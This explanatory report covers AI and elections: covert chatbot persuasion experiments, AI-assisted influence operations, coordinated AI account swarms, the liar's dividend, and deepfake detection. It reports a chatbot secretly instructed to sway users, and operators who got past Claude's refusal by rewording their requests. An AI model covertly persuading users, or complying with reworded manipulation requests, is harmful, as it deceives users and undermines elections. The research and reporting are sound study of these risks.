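| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Covert chatbot, people who received the message, with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert chatbot, everyone who received the message | 0.068 |
| Covert chatbot, the whole group | 0.034 |

The 24-hour figure is the least reliable, because the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the data, and people who had just been discussing money may differ from the rest. If it is accurate, fading would roughly halve the effect, and the number of people who missed the message would halve it again. The remaining factor of about 2.5 is probably due to how little the covert chatbot said. Its remarks naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations.

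In a separate survey experiment, the same two models did persuade people, moving opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the small effect either. Earlier in the summer, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it had secret instructions to defend social media's effects on mental health. That moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks the effect was too small to detect.

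A company could give its chatbot more forceful instructions, but users might object. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the service biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they used it as much as the other participants did during the experiment.

### How far the field experiment applies to elections

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, because persuasion should be easier on an obscure subject. There would also be fewer chances to persuade people on some subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations on their service and abortion in 0.04 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems. However, the experiment did not test opinions of candidates, and a chatbot could help or hurt a candidate through many subjects at once.

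Several other features of the experiment may have made the measured effect too small. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the covert remarks began, and the researchers had told them they might encounter persuasive material. On the other hand, participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities than usual to influence them. The sample also leaned heavily Democratic.

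The result is least informative about people who ask a chatbot how to vote. Because they start the political conversation themselves, the survey experiments are a better guide to what might happen next. Such people seem to be rare. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. But even a tiny share of a popular chatbot's conversations can involve many people, and the chatbot's owner, unlike a forger, would not have to find an audience.

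### Influence operations that use AI text

The best evidence on covert political uses of chatbots comes from the companies that run them, because they can read what users typed. But these companies can describe only the accounts they caught, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

AI lets small teams produce a great deal of political content. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account. An automated system rewrote real news for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions. More than 250 fake accounts on X promoted the sites. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, the party ousted in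 2024. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and intended the stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters.

Anthropic also found a commercial service for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which it linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The service combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and ran about 1,000 fake X accounts. Claude refused some of the work, including a fabricated dossier that it identified as political defamation, but the operators reworded their requests and continued building the service. Their dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, which Anthropic could not verify. Many of the views would have been artificial, since customers could order them. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to real communities.

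Most of the operations in these reports reached few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in Argentina, run partly from Pakistan, whose Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that Chinese posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills did not spread meaningfully. A Russian campaign built around a fake research institute did slightly better. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its other social media posts drew few views.

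A Russian operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI reasonably concludes from this unplanned comparison that the accounts' followings mattered more than the AI text.

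Operators can also place their material in outlets that already have an audience. Several African news websites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed scholar. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and a ChatGPT user probably based in Russia had generated at least some of the articles. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write material for outlets with existing readers and viewers, including articles for Moldovans before their 2025 parliamentary election. Even so, the one exact match that Anthropic found on Telegram had only about 2,000 views.

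The companies' reports give views, followers and places of publication, which don't measure whether readers changed their minds. The reports also miss operators who run models on their own computers. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help, as part of a programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

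### Coordinated AI accounts

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of something more advanced. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. A swarm needs little human supervision and can operate across several platforms.

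Their main concern is false consensus. People often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and agreement among strangers looks like good evidence if the strangers made up their minds independently. A swarm could post as hundreds of apparently independent people in each of many online communities, matching each community's style. Earlier experiments give this argument some support, since edited videos misled people when other users seemed to endorse them. The paper also suggests that swarms could harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life, or test thousands of messages to find which ones keep voters at home.

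Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. They cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns, fabricated news outlets and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network as evidence that AI-supported interference has already begun, though none of these meets their definition of a swarm. The Pravda network copies articles across hundreds of little-read websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

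The Malaysian service comes closer. It managed accounts in bulk and made them look real for a while before using them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked for code to log in to accounts and manage their interactions on several platforms. But people still chose the targets and requested the content, and neither company describes accounts that ran a political campaign largely on their own. This could change quickly, because the components of a swarm already exist. A successful swarm would also be hard to recognise, so the lack of known examples is weaker evidence that there are none than it would be for fake videos.

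Cheaper labour may not help propaganda reach more people, however. On Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to pose as Americans. A later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of human-run operations by working faster and learning from each attempt. That would help if the Russian posts failed because they were too few or too clumsy, but less so if most people never followed the accounts.

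They recommend that platforms catch swarms by looking for accounts whose activity is too closely coordinated to be independent, without judging whether the posts are true. A swarm that varied its writing and posting times would be harder to detect. Genuine campaigners also post in sudden bursts about the same subject, so a system strict enough to catch a careful swarm could silence real voters.

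## Whether AI fakes make people doubt true recordings

A voter who dismisses a genuine recording is as badly informed as one who believes a fake. Some writers consider such doubt the greater danger, because a fake can deceive only the people who see it, while knowing that fakes exist could make anyone doubt anything. Experiments support part of this argument, showing that politicians can gain support by calling a true report fake and that general warnings about deepfakes can lead people to reject real videos. There is much less evidence that blaming AI works better than an ordinary lie, or that AI has lowered trust in news and elections.

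### What counts as a liar's dividend

A politician collects a liar's dividend when a damaging recording or report is true, he claims it is fake, and he keeps more support than he would have kept by responding differently. Some people use the term more loosely. The American Prospect's *American politics inundated with AI deepfakes* (2026), for example, applies it to the general erosion of trust in real images. On the strict definition, Šimečka's denial in Slovakia doesn't qualify, because the recording of him really was fake. Nor does a voter's own decision to disbelieve a real clip, since nobody has lied to her about it. The size of the dividend is:

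dividend = support after the false claim − support after the alternative response

The alternative might be silence, an apology or a plain "I never said that". Only a comparison with the plain denial can show whether mentioning fakes adds anything to an ordinary lie.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two ways a false claim that real evidence is fake could work. One is by creating uncertainty about the evidence. In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and that people should be patient. A voter who wants to be accurate may be unsure what happened and judge the government less harshly.

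Calling a recording fake can also give a politician's supporters a reason to rally. When tapes emerged of Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, making derogatory remarks about women and Black people, he accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" to disrupt a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. That accusation gives his supporters someone else to blame, and they may stand by him even if they don't really believe the tapes are fake.

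### Experiments with false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. They used real clips of four former politicians, two from each party, making insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Participants saw a clip or read a report based on its transcript, depending on the experiment. Some participants, chosen at random, then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story or video fake, while others saw no response. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

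Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table gives the gain in support over silence, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Format of the scandal | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear gain | 0.14 |

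When a scandal is reported in text, a politician can regain a fairly large amount of support with a single short statement. In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. That fell to between 32 and 34 per cent when the politician responded with a false claim.

The researchers had expected claims of uncertainty to work best on independents and claims blaming opponents to work best on the politician's own party, but both worked across the political spectrum. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party. This makes it hard to say which mechanism was at work. The evidence on belief is also mixed. In the last experiment, which used the clearest question, the share who believed the politician had made the remarks fell from 44 per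 cent to about 35, but earlier experiments had found no clear change.

The claims may have worked less well against video because people thought it was harder to fake. But the statements also differed, as politicians in the text version said that a story was false, while those in the video version made the bolder claim that somebody had manufactured a deepfake. It is unclear why blaming opponents worked against video in 2022 but not in 2021. More people had heard of deepfakes by 2022 (92 per cent, up from 78), but if that were the reason, the claim stressing uncertainty should have started working too. The 2022 experiment also used a different survey company and took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger.

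The most useful experiment on what AI adds compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The false claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that liars today may gain little more than liars did in the past. They also suggest that plain denials may work better now because people already know about fakes, a possibility their experiment could not test.

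### A larger dividend for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that the earlier conclusion about video was premature. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in a German sample a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

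People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale, roughly one standard deviation. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. The average answer moved from almost exactly "undecided" to somewhat towards "manipulated" for one politician, and from slightly towards "not manipulated" to almost exactly "undecided" for the other.

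This effect is far bigger than the one Schiff and colleagues found, but much of it probably comes from the comparison with an apology. A politician who apologises has confirmed the charge, so almost any denial would look better. The researchers' own analysis supports this, since it attributes only 0.20 of the 1.22 points to people thinking the video was fake. The participants also knew nothing about these politicians and could not vote for them. A comparison with silence, or with a politician who simply said he was sober, would be much more informative.

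Neither team showed participants an AI fake, so the realism of current fakes could affect the results only by changing what people think AI can do. Video generators have improved greatly since early 2024, so the claim that a real video is a deepfake may now sound more plausible. Repeating these experiments today could well show a larger liar's dividend for video.

### When politicians blamed AI

In July 2023 a leaked recording appeared to capture the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others speaking offensively about the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said on X that opponents had made it with AI, using publicly available samples of the speakers' voices. Later investigations found that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked replies to his post. Two of them (1.9 per cent) accepted his explanation,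 and 91.4 per cent expressed distrust.

Many of the people who replied to Ardol on X argued that AI could not yet produce three people talking over one another, with inside jokes and a navigation device in the background. That argument was sensible in 2023 but gets weaker every year. Others said they had long known what Ardol was like, which would count against him however good the technology became. People who reply to a politician on X are not a representative sample of Sudanese voters.

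In September 2025 Donald Trump said a video of items being thrown from a White House window was AI-generated, although his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026). He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The video was unlikely to lose him votes, so he had little to gain from calling it fake.

People also reject genuine footage without a politician telling them to. During the 2026 war with Iran, viewers dismissed a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI, according to Techblog's *«Είναι AI»* (2026), and he posted a "proof of life" video in response. In Gabon, as Schiff and colleagues recount, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup. In both cases the doubts hurt the person in the video, whereas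 a liar's dividend would help him.

A vague claim is harder to check than one about a particular recording. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery but did not say which images he meant, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*. He may have been right, since real and fabricated pictures can easily circulate together, but nobody can test his claim without knowing which images to examine.

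These cases can't show how often the tactic succeeds, because investigators can only count a denial as false once they have authenticated the recording. The most successful liars may be the ones whose recordings are still in dispute. The tactic can also succeed without AI. Fouts called tapes of himself "phony, engineered", and the voters of Warren re-elected him in 2019 even though experts had confirmed the tapes were genuine. Litigants have also tried calling genuine evidence fake in court, where a judge can demand proof.

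### Whether warnings make people reject real videos

News coverage and public-awareness campaigns could create distrust even if politicians never mentioned AI. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two online experiments in 2020. They placed a short warning above a political video for a random half of participants. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that software could now make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say that the video was fake.

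In the experiment with 1,396 people, an actor playing a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some participants saw the real recording and others saw a deepfake of it. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and suspicion of the real video by 0.73 points. The difference could be due to chance, but the warning clearly did not help people tell the videos apart.

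The other experiment used genuine 2002 footage of Mitt Romney, a prominent Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Ternovski and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,925 people who knew his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent. It also cut by 14 percentage points the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion, so some people came away with a false belief about his record.

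These experiments probably overstate the effect of a news story about deepfakes. A warning directly above a video looks like a hint about that video, and the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They also chose statements that viewers had good reason to find surprising. But people may hear such warnings many times during a campaign.

More specific advice may do less damage. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, gave 1,200 Americans different kinds of training in spotting AI-made pictures. The most effective kind showed examples of common errors, such as impossible reflections, and raised the share of fakes that people identified from 61 to 74 per cent. People given this training recognised 80 per cent of real pictures as real, compared with 84 per cent without training.

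Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training did not make people more sceptical of real pictures. Their first sample doesn't establish this, because the result is compatible with anything from a one-point improvement to a nine-point fall in recognising real pictures. A second sample of 600 people was more reassuring about the illustrated examples, since people recognised 83 per cent of real pictures with or without them. But people in that sample who had learned through a game correctly identified 9.2 percentage points more of the fakes and 8.5 points fewer of the real pictures.

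Because most pictures online are real, the game could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose 66 out of every 1,000 election images are AI-made, which is the corrected estimate from the Canadian study of 2025. Someone who had played the game and then looked at 1,000 images would catch about six more fakes (0.092 × 66) but reject about 79 more real pictures (0.085 × 934). The experiment showed people twice as many fakes as real pictures, so training that looks harmless in a test like this could leave voters worse informed.

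Labels don't entirely prevent such mistakes. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises an experiment in which people watched correctly labelled real and fake videos of Joe Biden. Asked afterwards, they correctly remembered 94 per cent of the statements from deepfakes as fake but only 84 per cent of those from real videos as real, so they were more likely to misremember a real statement as fake than the reverse.

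### Surveys of worry and trust

Shortly before the 2024 election, 57 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were very or extremely concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the candidates. In June 2025, 53 per cent told Pew that they had little or no confidence that they could tell AI-made material from human work.

Worry is poor evidence of harm, because people can worry about something they have never encountered. Several databases of AI content from the 2024 campaigns held fewer than 100 examples each, so most of those 57 per cent can't have been reacting to deepfakes they had seen. Many had probably read about the danger. In March 2021, Ternovski and colleagues found about 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes on five popular American news sites, and 62.5 per cent of them used words such as "threat" or "danger".

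Americans' trust in the mass media has fallen from 72 per cent in 1976 to 28 per cent in September 2025, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded for those with a great deal or a fair amount of trust. But it was already down to 32 per cent in 2016, before the first deepfakes, and it rose to 45 per cent in 2018, just as they were becoming known. AI may have contributed to the decline since then, but a national poll can't show whether it did, because politics and the media have also changed and there is no similar country without AI to compare with.

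The experiments don't fill this gap. Schiff and colleagues found that a false claim of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no clear reduction compared with an apology. Both tested only a single claim. In the American experiments, trust also started at only 23 to 33 per cent, so it had limited room to fall.

Trust in elections depends heavily on who wins. After Trump lost the 2020 election, 21 per cent of his voters told Pew that it had been run well. After he won in 2024, 93 per cent said so, even though AI fakes had become much easier to make.

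## How well people and software detect fakes

People tell AI fakes from real recordings only slightly better than they would by guessing. Software does much better on the kinds of fakes its developers trained it on, but often fails on fakes that have circulated online. Even an accurate detector can flag more real clips than fake ones if fakes are rare.

### Human judgement

Half the items in a typical test are fake, so guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. The margin of error runs from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, so people may have done no better than guessing.

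| Medium | Average accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |

The margins of error are too wide to show that people are better at one medium than another. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise result by pooling 36 studies of still pictures of faces. Average accuracy was 56.1 per cent, which is clearly above chance but only about six more correct answers per hundred faces than guessing would give.

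Voters may be better at detecting fakes of politicians they know well. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cites a large study of fabricated political speeches in which accuracy was at least 80 per cent. Those participants could presumably notice when a familiar politician sounded odd or said something out of character, which listeners cannot do with a little-known council candidate.

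### Cloned voices

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden call. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two real people with similar voices, so they weren't calling every pair a match.

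Another 300 listeners heard single clips, knowing that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices. The clips averaged about five seconds, and longer ones were easier to judge, so a 40-second robocall may be easier to recognise as fake.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Their 50 British listeners judged 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real voices to be human, a gap that could be due to chance. Other listeners, who heard the same real recordings mixed with less convincing AI voices, judged 81 per cent of the real recordings to be human. Good clones seem to make people doubt real voices too. The researchers had removed breaths and excluded recordings with obvious reading mistakes,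 which may have made the real speakers sound less human than usual.

### Confidence and training

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 imitation scam calls to 22 people, who correctly classified only 37.5 per cent as human or AI and often had moderate to high confidence in their wrong answers. Participants listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both the AI and human voices. The experiment used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so the worse-than-chance score may reflect those particular voices more than people's general ability to detect fakes.

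Overconfidence may depend on the medium. In *Is this real?* (2026), people judging pictures of faces performed near chance and tended to call fakes real, but they had little confidence in those judgements.

Training helps somewhat in some experiments. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65 per cent in studies that gave people feedback, software support or other help, and Stockner and colleagues found 62.2 per cent for faces. Cloned speech may be harder to learn to detect. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues played 30 people about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". The listeners' brains began to respond differently to the two kinds of speech, but the listeners barely improved at telling them apart.

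Combining many people's judgements can work better than training them individually. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) describes an experiment in which individuals identified 66 per cent of deepfake videos, while their pooled verdict was right 80 per cent of the time. Pooling works because different people make different mistakes. It would probably work less well in a comment thread, where people can copy one another's mistakes.

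### How detectors work

Most detectors learn to recognise statistical traces that generators leave in their output. Developers label a collection of real and fake files, then train a neural network to score them from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), repeatedly adjusting it to bring its scores closer to the labels. The network can detect patterns that no viewer would notice, such as faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. Someone must then choose a threshold, often 0.5, above which the software classifies a file as fake.

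Software that checks audio often converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Most voice generators produce their final audio with a vocoder, which tends to leave faint marks in the spectrogram. Sun and colleagues describe a detector trained to identify the vocoder as well as classify the speech as real or fake, which forced it to learn those marks.

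Other detectors check whether a recording is consistent with a human body and the physical world. A speaker's vowels depend on tongue position and the shape of the throat and mouth, and neighbouring sounds blend as the tongue moves. Software can match a recording to its transcript, measure each vowel and consonant, and look for unnatural timing or resonance. Sun and colleagues report that voice generators tend to sound like an average speaker and lose individual habits such as a creaky tone. In video, an examiner can check whether the lips close on a "p" or a "b". Boháček and Farid think forgers will find such inconsistencies hard to avoid. However, each check works on only some fakes and often needs a person to mark up the footage.

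A detector can also compare a clip with known recordings of the person it claims to show. Boháček and Farid built one for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, after a crude deepfake in March 2022 showed him surrendering to Russia. Their software tracked 20 features of his face and head and 12 measurements of his shoulders, elbows and wrists. It then calculated how closely each of the 496 possible pairs of these features moved together over ten seconds. For example, Zelenskyy's nods are closely tied to his hand movements. The software learned his usual pattern from 506 minutes of genuine video and rejected clips that didn't fit it.

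The software detected only 17.4 per cent of the clips from three specially made lip-sync fakes when it analysed the face alone, and 12.1 per cent when it analysed gestures alone. Using both, it detected 94.9 per cent and accepted 97.1 per cent of genuine clips. The test included only about three minutes of deepfakes of Zelenskyy. The genuine clips overlapped by five seconds, and the researchers divided them randomly between training and testing, so the software had probably been trained on parts of many test clips.

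That approach needs hours of footage and a separate model for each person. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate model by training one system on genuine videos of many people. The system flattens each face into a standard map, where each point always represents the same part of the face, and compares the maps from a suspicious clip with maps from genuine videos of that person. It handled heavy compression and shrinking better overall than the rival methods tested. But it does not analyse sound, so it would miss a cloned voice laid over real footage.

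### Why detectors fail

Researchers often evaluate detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold above which a file is labelled fake, so a detector with a high AUC can still make many mistakes if its threshold is badly chosen.

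New generators are a serious problem for detection software because they may leave traces that were not in its training data. Mai and colleagues found in *Warning* (2023) that speech detectors were perfect on material similar to their training data but had an AUC of 0.25 on unfamiliar material. That is worse than guessing, because the detectors usually rated real speech as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

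Retraining detectors on new fakes helps for a while. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a detector from their company, BitMind, which pays outsiders to compete at making new fakes and improving the software that catches them. On videos from generators that an older version hadn't been trained on, updates raised the detector's AUC from 0.864 to 0.936, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

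Compression and re-recording can erase the traces that detectors rely on. On a large set of manipulated images, the BitMind detector's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.855 when the images were compressed and to 0.799 when they were shrunk. Sun and colleagues list background noise, room echo and re-recording among the things that defeat audio detectors. A forger can play a voice clone through a loudspeaker and record it on a phone. Forwarding a clip can have a similar effect unintentionally, because many platforms compress uploads.

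Partial edits are hard to detect because many detectors are designed on the assumption that a file is either entirely real or entirely fake. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was 31 per cent lower on videos in which some faces were fake and others were real. Image detectors have a similar weakness. The White House posted an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, and most of the tools tested for The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) classified it as real.

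Even after retraining on recent examples, the audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were about 7 per cent less accurate on speech in languages other than English. Background music, which a forger can add in seconds, lowered accuracy by 18 per cent, mostly because the detectors missed more fakes.

Users can also choose the wrong tool. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes a detector that rated a face swap of Vladimir Putin as probably real. Its developers had trained it to recognise wholly AI-generated images, not face swaps.

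### Tests on fakes from the internet

Chandra and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. The table shows the average AUC of three freely available detectors for each medium, both on the older datasets their developers used and on the new collection. It also shows the accuracy of the best commercial product.

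| Medium | AUC on older data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 82% |

The free detectors did little better than guessing on the new collection. Chandra and colleagues put the average fall in scores at 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images, although the video scores in their table give a fall of about 41 per cent. People had submitted many of the files because they were unsure whether the files were real, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of posts.

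The result for commercial audio detectors is probably too favourable. When the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors called it fake. They therefore could not count an untraced fake as a miss if it had fooled the commercial detectors.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, mostly American. The best commercial tool got 93.5 per cent of the images right, but none of the three that could handle video scored above 77.3 per cent. A program that called every video fake would have scored 81.5 per cent, because most of the videos were fake. Only 32 images and 32 videos were real, too few to measure precisely how often the tools mistake real material for fakes.

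The video results also show why the threshold matters. Hive Moderation had the highest AUC of the three commercial tools, 0.78, but got only 44.5 per cent of the videos right. A different threshold would have helped, but a user with one clip cannot work out what that threshold should be.

ChatGPT did well in the same tests, with an AUC of 0.97 for images and 0.85 for videos. Lin and colleagues note that paid chatbots can look things up online. ChatGPT may therefore have found published fact-checks of some of these fakes, which would not exist for a new fake.

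Newer tests show modest progress. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the BitMind detector had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial products in the original test. Miyachi and Uys, who reported the BitMind results, were testing their own product. They also report that the detector catches only 24 per cent of fakes at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of real videos.

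The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools caught simple AI portraits but struggled with an invented scene of a seaside port. The tools were generally better at recognising real images than fake ones. Two products, Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised AI audio even after it was heavily altered, so detectors may do much better than human listeners on cloned voices.

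### When most clips are real

Suppose a platform scans 100,000 clips, of which 1 per cent are fake. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real clips.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

The share of flagged clips that are fake is:

900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) = 0.154, or about 15 per cent

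If one clip in 100 is fake, a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of real clips and 95 per cent of fakes will still be wrong about most of the clips it flags, because real clips far outnumber fakes. If one clip in 1,000 were fake, fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged clips would be fake.

Reducing false alarms helps, but it usually means missing more fakes. In a set of 99,000 real clips and 1,000 fakes, a detector matching BitMind's video result at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 990 real clips and 240 fakes, and miss the other 760 fakes. With the error rates of the detector used to count AI images in the Canadian election, about half the flagged clips would be fake. In the Canadian sample, the share was probably closer to 87 per cent, because AI images were more common there.

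If the platform automatically removed everything its detector flagged, it would delete more than five real clips for every fake. It would probably make more mistakes with phone footage and speech in less-tested languages, where detectors are less reliable. A detector can estimate whether AI made a clip but not whether the clip is meant to deceive, so some of the 900 fakes might also be jokes or openly labelled campaign material.

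The same detector could still help choose which clips people should check. Reviewers would check 5,850 clips instead of 100,000, and about one in six or seven would be fake. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the list to 810 fakes and about 250 real clips, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Detectors trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes.

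### Checking one suspicious clip

A newsroom usually examines a clip because something already seems wrong with it. Suppose an anonymous account posts a recording of a candidate the night before an election, the candidate denies it, and an editor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is fake. With the same detector, a flag would raise that to:

(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.947, or about 95 per cent

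If the detector did not flag the clip, the chance that it was fake would fall to about 10 per cent, which is still high for something the newsroom is about to broadcast.

This calculation assumes that the detector's error rates apply to this clip. On a compressed video from an unknown generator, the detector might catch only 75 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 25 per cent of real clips, an accuracy close to the best commercial result on Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos. A flag would then raise the editor's estimate of the probability that the clip is fake from 50 per cent to only 75 per cent.

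Using more detectors can make an editor more likely to mistake a real recording for a fake if the editor considers only the positive results. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of real recordings, the chance that at least one flags a given real recording is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A politician who wants to call a real recording fake could run it through several detectors and publish only the result that suits him.

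The New York Times advises supporting any detector's result with other research. Chandra and colleagues did this when they labelled their collection, using reverse image searches to find original sources and comparing short clips with full-length recordings. An editor can also look for footage from another angle, ask people who were there, or check for a watermark, though a missing watermark proves little. These checks take time. Tracing the original can also expose a real video with a false caption.

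## Watermarks, origin records and labels

AI companies can make their output easier to detect by hiding a watermark in the picture or sound, attaching an origin record to the file, or both. Platforms can then read these marks and show viewers a disclosure label. The marks are more reliable than guesswork, but social media companies lose or ignore many of them. In experiments, labels make people believe fakes somewhat less, but the fakes still influence them.

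### How a watermark works

Google's watermark, SynthID, is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels that people shouldn't notice. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that a neural network called an encoder adds the pattern after the generator has finished, so Google can use the encoder with any generator. A second network, the decoder, estimates whether a picture contains the pattern, without needing the original picture or the prompt. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

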